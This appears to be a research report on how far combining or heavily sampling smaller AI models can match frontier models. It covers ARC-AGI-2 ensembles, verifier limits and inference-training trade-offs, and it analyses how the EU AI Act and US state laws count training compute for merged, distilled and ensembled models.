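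The system begins with eight attempts and stops there if they agree strongly. Otherwise it makes all 29 attempts, and three copies of GPT-5.2 judge them. Each judge reads the reasoning behind every attempt in a single long prompt, then picks a first choice, worth two points, and a second, worth one. A judge may also combine parts of several attempts into a new answer. The two grids with the most points become the final guesses. Land also tried a panel with one judge from each developer, but it did worse.

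### What the combination added

ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, ran the system on 120 unpublished puzzles and announced the result on 3 February. Land's paper lists that day's leaderboard.

| System | Score | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Land's ensemble | 72.9% | $38.99 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 54.2% | $15.72 |
| Gemini 3 Pro with Poetiq's refinement software | 54.0% | $30.57 |
| GPT-5.2, highest reasoning setting (best member) | 52.9% | $1.90 |
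| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | $2.40 |

The ensemble beat its best member by 20 points, at about 20 times the cost. Land's abstract reports a margin of 18.7 points over "the best standalone frontier models", but that comparison is with GPT-5.2 Pro, which was not a member of the ensemble. The abstract also attributes the 54.0 percent score to Gemini 3 Pro alone, although the startup Poetiq had added software that repeatedly revises the model's answers.

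To find out where the gain came from, Land analysed a separate run on the 120 public puzzles, which contain 167 test grids.

| Way of choosing the two guesses | Grids solved, of 167 |
|---|---|
| The two most common answers | 120 |
| Judges, choosing among the attempts | 127 |
| Judges, also allowed to build a new answer | 128 |
| A perfect judge, choosing among the attempts | 144 |

A plain vote would have solved 72 percent of the grids. The judges solved seven more grids, all with the right answer in the minority. On one grid, 12 attempts gave one wrong answer, eight gave another, and only one was right. The judges found that the attempts differed only in how they treated the border, and used the two guesses to cover both possibilities. Judging made up 13 percent of the total cost, so it was a cheap improvement, but most of the advantage over a single answer seems to come from making many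 attempts.

The analysis doesn't show how much the mixture of models contributed. Land never ran the system with one model removed, because a full run cost about $2,400. GPT-5.2 made 21 of the 29 attempts and did all the judging. The best available control is a system Poetiq built on GPT-5.2 alone, which writes a program for each puzzle, tests and repairs it, and combines several runs. According to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025), Poetiq reported 75 percent on the public puzzles for under $8 each. Land reported 76.1 percent on the same puzzles at $19.69 each. The scores differ by little more than one puzzle, and neither result was independently verified. As with Self-MoA, one good model used many times did nearly as well as a mixture.

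The ensemble lost its lead nine days after it was announced, when Google's *Gemini 3 Deep Think* reported 84.6 percent for a new version of a single model's reasoning mode. That score, also verified by ARC Prize, was 11.7 points above the ensemble's. Deep Think may owe part of its score to heavy inference compute, since an earlier preview had cost $77.16 per puzzle. Land had predicted in his paper that the gap between a fixed ensemble and its best member would narrow as models improve. The results in Symbolica's *SotA ARC-AGI-2 Results with REPL Agents* (2026) fit that prediction. The company's software, which lets one model work through a puzzle by running code, raised Claude Opus 4.5's score on the public puzzles by 20 points but raised the stronger GPT-5.2's by only 10.

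All three models in Land's ensemble were frontier models, so the result measures how much combining such models can add on one kind of puzzle, not what an ensemble of sub-threshold models could reach. The system's repeated attempts are more useful for judging sub-threshold models, because a developer can use inference compute in this way with only one model.

### Finding a right answer and recognising it

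If a model solves a problem with probability p on each try, and the tries are independent, the chance that at least one of k tries succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that succeeds once in a hundred tries has a 63 percent chance of at least one success in 100 tries, and 92 percent in 250. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, call the share of problems with at least one right answer the coverage. To estimate it, they generate N answers to a problem, count the c right ones, and calculate how often a random selection of k would include one of those:

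1 − (N − c choose k) / (N choose k)

If two of ten answers are right, for example, a random selection of three includes at least one right answer 53 percent of the time. Averaged over many problems, coverage often rises by a roughly constant amount with each tenfold increase in tries. A few tries are enough to solve the easy problems, and each remaining problem needs far more.

Coverage is useful only if the system can pick out the right answer. Unit tests can do this for software. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bugs, DeepSeek-Coder-V2 fixed 15.9 percent with one try and 56 percent with 250, while the best system at the time fixed 43 percent with one. Five tries with the DeepSeek model also fixed more bugs than one try with GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for less than a third of the price. However, the same tests were used to select the fixes and to score them. A programmer facing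 a new bug may not have a test that can identify the right fix.

On MATH, the competition problems, nothing checks the answer automatically. Brown and colleagues sampled Llama 3 8B up to 10,000 times per problem.

| | 100 tries | 10,000 tries |
|---|---|---|
| At least one right answer | 82.9% | 98.44% |
| Right answer chosen, best of the tested methods | 40.50% | 41.41% |

The tested methods were voting and reward models (networks trained to score answers). Using a hundred times more inference compute raised coverage by 15 points but improved the usable result by less than one point.

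Even with a perfect checker, a larger k doesn't help if p is zero or close to it. The Pythia models, with up to 12 billion parameters, solved none of the programming problems in the CodeContests collection in 10,000 tries per problem. Brown and colleagues suspect that Pythia had seen too little code in training.

### When the check makes mistakes

Real tests let some wrong answers through. Suppose a system generates answers until one passes a check. If p is the chance that an answer is right, T the chance that the check accepts a right answer, and F the chance that it accepts a wrong one, then the share of accepted answers that are right is

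p T / ( p T + (1 − p) F )

The system's accuracy can't exceed this figure, however many tries it makes. With T = 1 and F = 0.1, a model that is right half the time reaches 91 percent, and one that is right 5 percent of the time reaches 34 percent. The weaker model produces so many wrong answers that most of those passing the check are wrong.

Checking each answer several times and taking the majority verdict helps only if the check's mistakes are random. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) describes a case in which 60 percent of the wrong answers are convincing enough to pass most checks. For a model that is 40 percent accurate, repeated checking lowers the ceiling on accuracy from 56 to 50 percent in this case, because it reliably approves the convincing mistakes.

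Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found that a model's accuracy on two sets of short programming tasks was strongly correlated with how often its wrong programs passed the tests. They concluded that when the tests are imperfect, no amount of resampling lets a weak model match a single try by a sufficiently strong one. When they counted the harm from accepting a wrong program, the best number of tries was often below ten.

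ARC-AGI-2 lies between checkable and open-ended tasks. A program can be tested on the example pairs, but several rules may fit those pairs and give different answers on the new grid. In one of Land's puzzles, the examples show water flowing downwards, and the test grid adds walls. Some attempts handled the walls correctly, but the judges discarded them and chose the majority answer. The judges discarded correct attempts on 17 grids, so they got 127 right where a perfect judge would have got 144.

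Essays, business plans and choices of research direction don't come with example pairs to test answers against, so the system has to rely on a vote, which requires answers that can be compared, or on another model's judgement, which can be wrong. *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), a theoretical study, concludes that money is better spent on extra inference compute than on extra training only if the judge is good and the task is easy enough.

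### The exchange rate

Developers can also use inference compute for longer reasoning or for searching through possible steps. *Trading off compute in training and inference* (Villalobos and Atkinson, 2023), written for Epoch AI, compares how much training compute several such techniques could save at equal performance. It gives the savings in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten.

| Kind of task | Extra inference compute | Training compute saved |
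|---|---|---|
| Most language tasks that need no special facts or skills | 1 to 2 orders | About 1 order |
| Tasks that divide into steps or easier parts | 2 to 3 orders | About 2 orders |
| Tasks with cheap checking and many parallel tries | 5 to 6 orders | 3 to 4 orders |

The saving in the last row depends heavily on how answers are selected. The figure comes mainly from AlphaCode, a 2022 programming system, scored by whether any of its samples was right. When AlphaCode could submit only ten programs per problem, the possible saving fell to about one order of magnitude of training compute, in exchange for 1.45 orders of magnitude more inference compute. Villalobos and Atkinson have low confidence in the larger figure because it extrapolates their curve over twice the range of the data. On an easier set of mathematics problems, performance levelled off even with unlimited submissions.

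Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* states that using ten times as much inference compute often helps as much as using roughly 3 to 10 times as much pretraining compute. This estimate rests partly on Villalobos and Atkinson's report, so it does not independently confirm theirs.

*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) gives a newer estimate based on reasoning models. Ruiloba Portilla was a fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which proposed the halt at 10^24 FLOP. The paper groups models by training compute and compares how many tokens the best in each group generated to reach a given score. It concludes that reducing training compute by one order of magnitude requires about 1.4 orders of magnitude more inference compute.

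The printed token counts give 1.16 orders of magnitude, not 1.4. To score 70 percent on GPQA Diamond, the models with a tenth of the training compute needed 1.6 million tokens for the whole test, and the others needed 111,300. That is a factor of 14.4, whereas 1.4 orders of magnitude would be a factor of 25. The "1.4" may have been taken by mistake from the digits of 14.4. Both values lie within Villalobos and Atkinson's range, so the general conclusion still holds, but the difference between them grows when the rate is applied to a larger gap in training compute.

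Tokens are also an imperfect measure of inference compute, as Ruiloba Portilla acknowledges. A model trained with a tenth of the compute is usually smaller, so it uses fewer FLOP per token. If it were a third of the size, as the Chinchilla ratio suggests, 14.4 times the tokens would take about five times the inference compute. The token-based rate may therefore overstate how much inference compute is needed to replace training.

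The rate at which inference can replace training varies greatly between tasks. Ruiloba Portilla compared OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b with gpt-oss-120b, which took nine times as much compute to train. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, the larger model gained about five times as much per additional token. On the tool-use test tau2-bench, the smaller model gained more. Each comparison covers only two levels of reasoning effort per model, so the exact ratios are uncertain. But the larger model generally had the advantage on harder tests, which suggests that inference is a poorer substitute for training on difficult tasks.

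### A fiftyfold gap

If saving one order of magnitude of training compute requires r more orders of magnitude of inference compute, then closing a G-fold gap in training compute takes G^r times as much inference compute. For a model trained with as much compute as Grok 4, G is 50 under a training limit of 10^25 FLOP and 500 under a limit of 10^24 FLOP.

| Orders of inference per order of training | Gap of 10 | Gap of 50 | Gap of 500 |
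|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 times | 50 times | 500 times |
| 1.16 (from the printed token counts) | 14 times | 93 times | 1,300 times |
| 1.4 (as published) | 25 times | 240 times | 6,000 times |
| 2 | 100 times | 2,500 times | 250,000 times |

At the published rate, closing a fiftyfold gap in training compute takes about 240 times more inference compute per answer. Whether this saves compute overall depends on the number of answers. Under the corrected Chinchilla formula, the best model for a training run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP has about 2.3 trillion parameters and uses 4.6 × 10^16 FLOP to write 10,000 tokens. Multiplying that by 240 gives 1.1 × 10^19 FLOP per answer, so the training compute saved would cover about 45 million answers. A service with 300 million questions a day would use that up in under four hours, while a company solving a few thousand difficult problems for its own research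 would use a tiny fraction of it. Villalobos and Atkinson likewise expect the most heavily amplified systems to be available only on a small scale.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* points out that although inference is paid for at each use, the cost of reaching a given level of capability drops quickly. Ruiloba Portilla puts the median fall at 73-fold per year on one index of benchmarks, though other ways of averaging gave figures from 27-fold to 32,000-fold. Cheaper inference makes the 240-fold increase easier to afford, but developers of larger models benefit from the same fall in price.

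*Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) finds that a developer who plans to use repeated sampling has a stronger reason to train a small model on far more text than the Chinchilla ratio suggests.

All these figures assume that the exchange rate holds across the whole gap, and it probably doesn't. Ruiloba Portilla's GPQA figure comes from a tenfold difference in training compute, or one order of magnitude, while a fiftyfold gap is 1.7 orders. In every period the analysis covers, scores stopped rising beyond some number of tokens, and models with more training compute scored higher at any given number of tokens. If a small model levels off at 75 percent and the frontier model scores 85, using 240 times more inference won't close the gap, and neither will any larger amount. Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many* also describes the exchange as limited to a certain span, often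 a few orders of magnitude.

Developers may have already used up part of that span. Villalobos and Atkinson measured the possible savings relative to models like GPT-4, which answered without long reasoning. They expected combinations of techniques to save at most two to three orders of magnitude on tasks whose answers are hard to check, and techniques that work in the same way to add little to each other. Current models at the frontier and below it reason at length by default, so a developer who gives a small model more time to think is competing with large models that already take that time.

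The plateaus are less certain because the number of tokens that models can use productively has grown on most of the benchmarks, and because Ruiloba Portilla's analysis leaves out repeated sampling with selection, the technique with the widest span. On tasks with a reliable automatic check, the three to four orders of magnitude that Villalobos and Atkinson estimate would cover a 50-fold or even 500-fold gap. They expect few economically important tasks to have such a check, but name hacking and chip design as possible exceptions.

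## The EU AI Act: which parts of a combined model are counted

The EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP applies to a model's "cumulative" compute, which can include more than one training run. The European Commission, which enforces this part of the AI Act, counts the compute used to train any weights that a developer merges or reuses, but not the compute used to train models that served only as teachers in distillation. Two developers who train the same small models can therefore have very different totals, depending on how they combine them.

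### Article 51 and recital 111

Under Article 51, a general-purpose AI model has "systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Commission can also designate a model it considers equivalent. The law presumes a model has high-impact capabilities once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP.

Article 51 doesn't define "cumulative". Recital 111, in the Act's explanatory preamble, describes cumulative computation as the computation used across all activities meant to enhance the model's capabilities before deployment. Its examples are pretraining, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. It mentions neither merging nor distillation.

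A provider (roughly, whoever develops a model and puts it on the EU market) must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold, or of learning that the model will pass it. The Commission expects providers to estimate training compute before the main pretraining run starts. A developer who plans ten runs and a merge from the outset would presumably have to include the merge in that estimate.

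### What the Commission counts

The European Commission explains how it interprets these provisions in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The guidelines don't bind developers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. The rules on counting compute, with examples, are in an annex (paragraphs 118 to 125). As a general rule, developers should account for all compute that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities.

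| Compute used for | Counted? |
|---|---|
| Updating the model's own weights, at any stage | Yes |
| Training the models whose weights a developer merges or averages | Yes |
| Training existing weights that a developer reuses, for example as a starting point | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that isn't public, including discarded samples | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is public | No |
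| Training the parent models used in distillation | No |
| Training reward models and other auxiliary models | No |
| Experiments that improved the model only through what people learned from them | No |
| Evaluating the model | No |

If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts toward its total, because the developer needed all of them to find those ten. Public synthetic data is exempt because developers may be unable to tell it apart from other public text. A developer could apparently lower its total by publishing its synthetic data, though competitors could then use it too.

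Estimates may be off by up to 30 percent. A developer whose true total is 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP could therefore report 9.5 × 10^24 in good faith.

The Commission uses a narrower count for its lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP, covering only compute that directly updates the model's weights. It normally treats a model that generates language as general-purpose above this threshold. A model of 10^24 FLOP would normally be well over it, so its developer already has duties on documentation and copyright. Passing 10^25 FLOP adds the duties for models with systemic risk.

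### Where one model ends and another begins

Applying these rules requires knowing which model the compute belongs to. The Commission admits that distillation and merging make this difficult, and it defines a model broadly. A model's lifecycle begins with its large pretraining run, and anything the same developer does to it afterwards counts as further development of the same model.

This works well for specialists like Cohere's, which all come from one base. It is much less clear how it applies to a system assembled from ten pretraining runs, because the definition doesn't say which run starts the lifecycle.

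The broad definition is also hard to reconcile with the exclusion for distillation. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), a post on the law blog Technology's Legal Edge, interprets the guidelines as counting the original model's compute when deciding whether a distilled version is general-purpose. Paragraph 122 suggests the opposite, because it excludes the parents' training. The blog's reading makes more sense if a distilled model is part of its parent's lifecycle.

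### A study that counts differently

In 2024 and 2025, the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service, asked outside experts for advice on these questions. One resulting study, by Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) in *Training Compute Thresholds*, carries a notice that it doesn't represent the Commission's position.

Erben and colleagues propose counting any compute that directly updated the final model's weights or created training inputs that depend on the model's current state. They would also let developers skip detailed tracking of activities that together use less than 20 percent of total compute, unless the regulator asks for it.

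For merged models, they count a shared base once and add the compute that each specialist used on its own. Averaging checkpoints from one run therefore adds nothing to the total. They don't add up the compute of an ensemble's members, since ensembling doesn't change any weights.

Mixtures of experts built from existing models were harder for them to settle. They ask whether "ten models, each trained with 1e25 FLOP" should count "as having used 1e26 FLOP in total", and they propose counting only the compute of the largest member. They concede that a developer could hide compute this way by combining one large model with many slightly smaller ones, but they had seen no evidence of it and preferred the simpler rule. They write that regulators may need to add up the compute of all the members if developers start to exploit the rule.

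The study isn't consistent on this point. Its annex adds up the compute of every component when developers combine separately trained models for text, images and sound. The study doesn't explain why a language model joined to an image model should count in full while ten joined language models count as one.

### Ten models of 3 × 10^24 FLOP

Suppose a developer trains ten models with 3 × 10^24 FLOP each. Each model is under the threshold, but their total training compute is three times the threshold. The table shows what the combined model would count as, ignoring any extra training after a merge or assembly. For distillation, the student is the same size as each teacher and learns from the same amount of text, so its own training also takes 3 × 10^24 FLOP.

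| Way of combining | Commission guidelines | Erben and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Merged, all pretrained separately | 3 × 10^25 | 3 × 10^25 |
| Merged, with a shared base of 2.5 × 10^24 | 7.5 × 10^24 | 7.5 × 10^24 |
| Assembled into a mixture of experts, all pretrained separately | 3 × 10^25 | 3 × 10^24 |
| Distilled, one teacher scores each piece of text | Unclear: 3 or 4 × 10^24 | 4 × 10^24 |
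| Distilled, all ten teachers score all the text | Unclear: 3 × 10^24 or 1.3 × 10^25 | 1.3 × 10^25 |
| Distilled, teachers write the text, which stays private | 4 × 10^24 | 3 × 10^24 |
| The same, with nine of every ten samples discarded | 1.3 × 10^25 | 3 × 10^24 |
| Ensembled | Probably 3 × 10^24 for each model | 3 × 10^24 for each model |

If the ten specialists share a base, the merged model counts as 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP for the base plus 0.5 × 10^24 for each specialist, or 7.5 × 10^24 in total. The Commission doesn't explicitly say that a shared base counts once, but the developer used that compute only once. The total stays below 10^25 as long as the base makes up at least three-quarters of each model's compute.

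In the distillation rows, the compute that counts depends on what the teachers do. One teacher's pass over all the student's text takes about a third of the student's training compute, or 10^24 FLOP, and ten such passes take 10^25. The Commission excludes the compute used to train the teachers and doesn't mention the compute used to run them. If the teachers generate text that stays private, the rule on synthetic data covers the compute used to run them. If they only score text, as in on-policy distillation, no specific rule applies, but the general rule seems to include the scoring because it contributes to the student's capabilities. Erben and colleagues explicitly count scoring but exclude reusable synthetic text.

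In every distillation row, neither text counts the 3 × 10^25 FLOP that went into training the teachers.

The difference grows with the number of specialists. The developer in the earlier example has a base of 5 × 10^24 FLOP and fifty specialists that each add 4 × 10^24. If the developer merges them, the result counts as about 2 × 10^26 FLOP under the guidelines. If the developer distils them into a copy of the base, the result counts as 5 × 10^24 plus the compute for the distillation, which is likely to be small. In Xie and colleagues' experiments, distillation preserved slightly more of the specialists' gains than merging did, so the developer would not have to give up performance to get the lower count.

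Paragraph 122 excludes the parents' training "whether or not the parent model coincides with the concerned model". That phrase can hardly exempt a model's own pretraining, and the Commission doesn't explain how far the exclusion goes. A regulator might still argue that the training of all fifty specialists should count, because they descend from one pretraining run and their training therefore belongs to a single model's lifecycle.

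DeepSeek-V4-Pro's estimated pretraining compute is only about 3 × 10^23 FLOP below the threshold, so counting its specialists' reinforcement learning could put the model above it.

The two texts differ just as widely for a mixture of experts. The FlexOlmo-style system of fifty experts considered earlier would count as about 4.5 × 10^26 FLOP under the guidelines, but as 10^25 FLOP, the compute of one expert and its anchor, under the largest-member rule.

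### Do combinations deserve a lower count?

Erben and colleagues argue that adding up compute overstates what combined models can do, because merging two independently trained models doesn't raise capability in proportion to their total compute. They also argue that ensembles rarely have abilities that none of their members had. They worry that a strict count would discourage useful techniques, such as merging parallel training branches, which some developers already do routinely.

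Merging experiments mostly support them. A merge of ten separately pretrained models with a combined count of 3 × 10^25 FLOP would almost certainly be weaker than a single model trained with that much compute. Their view of ensembles also holds up fairly well, since even the large gain of Land's ensemble on ARC-AGI-2 probably came more from repeated attempts than from mixing models.

The evidence for the largest-member rule is weaker, because FlexOlmo clearly outscored its best member. Counting only the largest member would leave out the training of all the others. Summing all members' training compute may give too high a figure, but it seems more accurate for mixtures of experts.

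An inflated count is also less of a problem because the developer can contest it. Along with its notification, the developer may submit evidence, such as benchmark results, that the model doesn't match the most advanced ones. The developer carries the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. The Commission doesn't accept safeguards as a reason for exemption, but a weak merged model could still be exempted from the extra duties.

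### Models the count misses

The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25 FLOP as having systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. The criteria in Annex XIII of the Act allow evidence other than compute, such as benchmark scores. The Commission has had this power since August 2025. A developer can ask for a reassessment six months after the designation at the earliest, and has to give new reasons.

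A student model distilled from fifty specialists could thus fall under the stricter duties if it were as capable as the best models of its date. It would then have high-impact capabilities as Article 51 defines them, whatever its compute. But its developer would not automatically have to notify the Commission, because only the compute threshold and the rule for modified models require notification until the Commission adopts further benchmarks. The Commission has to find any other model itself, probably after its release.

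Designation doesn't fit ensembles well because the Act separates models from the AI systems built out of them, and the Commission designates models. If ten ordinary models reach frontier-level capabilities only when they work together, none of them has the capabilities that would justify designating it. The Commission might treat the ensemble as one model under its broad definition, but it doesn't mention this possibility in its guidelines.

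The Act requires the Commission to update the threshold as technology changes. Erben and colleagues recommended raising it to 10^26 FLOP so that regulators can concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced models. At that level, the ten-model merge in the table would no longer trigger the presumption.

### Combining other developers' models

The Commission has a separate rule for cases where someone combines models without having trained any of them. A company that modifies another developer's model becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification uses more than a third as much compute as the original model's training. If the company can't find out or estimate the original's training compute, the limit is a third of 10^25 FLOP for an original with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP for any other. When the original has systemic risk and the modification passes the limit, the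 Commission presumes that the modified model also has systemic risk.

The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes this as a high bar that most fine-tuning does not reach. All the additional training for Sukhbaatar and colleagues' mixture of experts took about 29 percent of the compute used to train Llama-2, just under the bar of one third.

The rule seems to be written for one original model and one modification. Suppose a company downloads ten open models from ten developers, each trained with 3 × 10^24 FLOP, and merges them by averaging their weights. The averaging takes almost no compute, so on a narrow reading the company has barely modified anything and has no provider's duties. But if one model is treated as the original, the other nine can be seen as part of the modification. Their training took nine times as much compute as the original's, which would make the company the provider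 of a model that counts as 3 × 10^25 FLOP.

The guidelines do not settle this case, but the one-third compute threshold is only an indicator. The Commission's test is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. A merge that brought ten mid-sized models near the frontier would meet that test, no matter how little compute the averaging used.

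### The case against counting synthetic data

Synthetic data is probably the hardest item to count. Erben and colleagues recommend not counting reusable synthetic data. Their advice draws on informal conversations with AI company employees and on measurement guidance from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

Erben and colleagues give several practical reasons. A developer may keep one generated answer in ten or one in a hundred, so the same training example can take very different amounts of compute to produce. Companies also buy data and may not know how the seller produced it. UltraFeedback, a collection of examples used to train models on human preferences, came from 17 models, many of them closed, with undisclosed compute. Even an auditor with the full dataset would struggle to tell which parts a model had written. Because the data can be used to train many other models, they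 think the compute used to generate it resembles the resources used to collect text more than the compute used for training.

They acknowledge that recital 111 names synthetic data generation, so the Commission could hardly ignore it. Counting every sample, including discarded ones, removes the problem of varying selection rates for developers who generate their own data. The problem remains for a developer who buys private data, because the rule depends on whether the data is public and makes no exception for data from outside suppliers.

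Leaving synthetic data out of the count would also widen the gap for distillation. In the example where ten teachers write the student's text, the developer uses a total of 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP if it discards nothing. Without the rule on synthetic data, only the student's own 3 × 10^24 FLOP would count.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission gained its main enforcement powers over general-purpose AI models on 2 August 2026. Its AI Office can now request technical documents, evaluate models, demand corrections and fine providers (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. Developers whose models were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

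In late August, the Commission asked companies, some of them Chinese, about their safety and security measures. In October it was reviewing replies from more than 30 of them, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). The Commission didn't name the companies, and receiving a request doesn't mean a company broke the rules. No enforcement reported so far seems to concern how developers count compute, including for merged or distilled models.

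The counting rules also appear unchanged. The European Commission's page for the *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) dates them to 18 July 2025. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* gives the year as 2026, which looks like a mistake. The EU did amend the Act in July 2026, and Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) lists later deadlines for high-risk systems, new prohibitions and stronger enforcement tools among the changes.

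If the Commission starts checking, combined models will be difficult to verify. Erben and colleagues suggest comparing a developer's figures with cloud companies' records, but note that a determined developer could spread its training across several providers. Even complete records would show ten separate runs but not the later merge. Erben and colleagues also propose investigating models that perform unusually well for their reported compute. That might expose a hidden merge or a large uncounted teacher, but it would also flag developers who had found a better way to train.

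## State laws in the United States, and the proposal to count a developer's whole project

California, New York and Illinois set their threshold at 10^26 FLOP, ten times the EU's. Their laws define a covered model in almost the same way, and the definition leaves open most of the questions about combined models that the European Commission answers in its guidelines. Researchers have proposed several broader rules, including one that counts all the compute a developer uses on a project.

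### One definition in three states

The first of the three laws was California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53. New York followed with the RAISE Act, whose amended text is in *S. 8828*. The third is Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which began as SB 315 and is now Public Act 104-0538. The engrossed Illinois bill, an earlier version of the act, defines its main terms in nearly the same words as the other two laws.

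All three apply to developers of "frontier models", which are foundation models trained with more than 10^26 operations. A foundation model is trained on a broad dataset, designed for general output and adaptable to many different tasks. The total includes the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer applies to an earlier foundation model. If a developer trains a base model with 8 × 10^25 FLOP and then applies 3 × 10^25 FLOP of reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1 × 10^26 and the result is a frontier model. The definitions include no test for whether a modification is "material".

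The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) calls this total "cumulative compute", the EU's term. Neither state's definition uses that term or has anything like the EU's reference to synthetic data.

The clause on later training closes a gap in an older California bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) explains that the bill would have counted fine-tuning only if the starting model was already above 10^26 FLOP. An earlier draft also covered models trained with enough compute that they could be expected to match a 2024 model above the threshold, but the legislature dropped that wording before passing the bill.

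Every developer of a frontier model must publish a transparency report when it releases the model and report critical safety incidents. A "large frontier developer" must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. A developer is large if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. In California and New York, the main civil penalties apply only to large developers.

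The revenue test has no effect on the compute count. It adds up the revenue of companies under common control, but none of the definitions has a rule for adding up their compute.

### The distillation clause that New York dropped

Under the first version of New York's RAISE Act, a model also counted as a frontier model if its developer had made it by distilling a frontier model and the compute cost more than $5 million, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025).

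An amendment later removed that clause. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first version in December 2025 and the amendment on 27 March 2026, with enforcement to start on 1 January 2027, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments*. The amendment repeals the entire first version, and its new definitions omit distillation. A National Law Review article describes the definition as including distilled models, but this is true only of the repealed text.

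Even the old clause would not have covered a student model trained from fifty teachers below the threshold, because the teacher had to be a frontier model. The first version's test for large developers also left out models below the threshold. A developer was large if it had trained at least one frontier model and had spent over $100 million in total on compute for training frontier models. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the amendment replaced this test with the one based on revenue.

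### Four kinds of combination under the state definitions

None of the three definitions mentions merging, mixtures of experts, distillation or ensembles. The table shows which training fits their wording and which questions they leave open.

| Combination | Training that fits the definition | Left open |
|---|---|---|
| Merge of specialists from one base | The base's training run, and fine-tuning or reinforcement learning applied to the base | Whether training on separate copies adds up after the merge |
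| Merge of separately pretrained models | One "original training run" | Whether one model can have several original runs |
| Assembled mixture of experts | The starting model's run, and any training after assembly | Whether experts trained in separate runs count together |
| Student of several teachers | The student's own training | Whether the teachers' training, or the compute used to run them, counts at all |
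| Ensemble | Each member's own training | Whether several models working together are one model |

In the earlier example, the developer has a base of 5 × 10^24 FLOP and fifty specialists that each add 4 × 10^24, so whether the merged model is a frontier model depends on how the training is counted. If all the specialists' training counts, the total is about 2 × 10^26 FLOP and the merged model is a frontier model. If only the base and one specialist count, the total is 9 × 10^24, less than a tenth of the threshold. The phrase "any subsequent fine-tuning" describes what each specialist received, but the definitions have no rule for fine-tuning done on fifty separate copies.

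The state definitions are hard to apply to ensembles because they all refer to training a "model". California and New York define an AI model as a kind of "engineered or machine-based system", without specifying whether several networks behind one interface form one such system. Both laws mention combining a model with "other software", but only in defining deployment and catastrophic risk, which doesn't affect which models count as frontier models.

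Under the California and New York texts, a company is a frontier developer only if it has itself used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 operations to train the frontier model. A company that downloads ten open models and averages their weights has used almost no compute itself, so it doesn't seem to meet this definition, however much compute went into the ten models combined. In the EU, by contrast, such a company might become the provider of the merged model. The Illinois bill is less explicit about who must have used the compute.

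By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions in SB 53. It has to consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will apply to them, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the result. Only the legislature can change the definitions. In SB 53's findings, the legislature acknowledged that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require new legislation.

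The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte in the U.S. House of Representatives, repeats the same definition but replaces "material modifications" with "substantial modification". It defines a substantial modification as a significant change in how a frontier model is deployed, such as releasing its weights. This wording fits a merge of sub-threshold models poorly, because none of the models being merged is a frontier model.

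### Counting everything spent on the project

Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) propose a much broader rule in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*. It would count all the compute a developer uses to develop a model, whether or not that compute went into the final weights. They worry that under any narrower rule, developers would move compute into exempt activities.

Their count includes three kinds of compute that a developer might want to leave out. The first is arithmetic that the final model didn't strictly need, such as multiplications by zero that the chips performed anyway. The second is work outside the model's own training run, including preparing data and training teacher models. The third is abandoned branches, such as nine models that a developer trained and rejected before choosing a tenth.

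Their main example is DeepSeek-V3, which learned partly from another DeepSeek model, R1. DeepSeek reported direct development costs of less than $6 million for V3. That figure left out the cost of training R1, which the original R1 paper didn't report.

Under this rule, a developer would gain nothing by choosing distillation over merging. If the developer with fifty specialists distils them into a copy of the base, Casper and colleagues would count the specialists' training, which the EU guidelines appear to leave out. The total would be about 2 × 10^26 FLOP, the same as for a merge. Treating the two methods alike seems reasonable, since both transfer most of what the specialists have learned.

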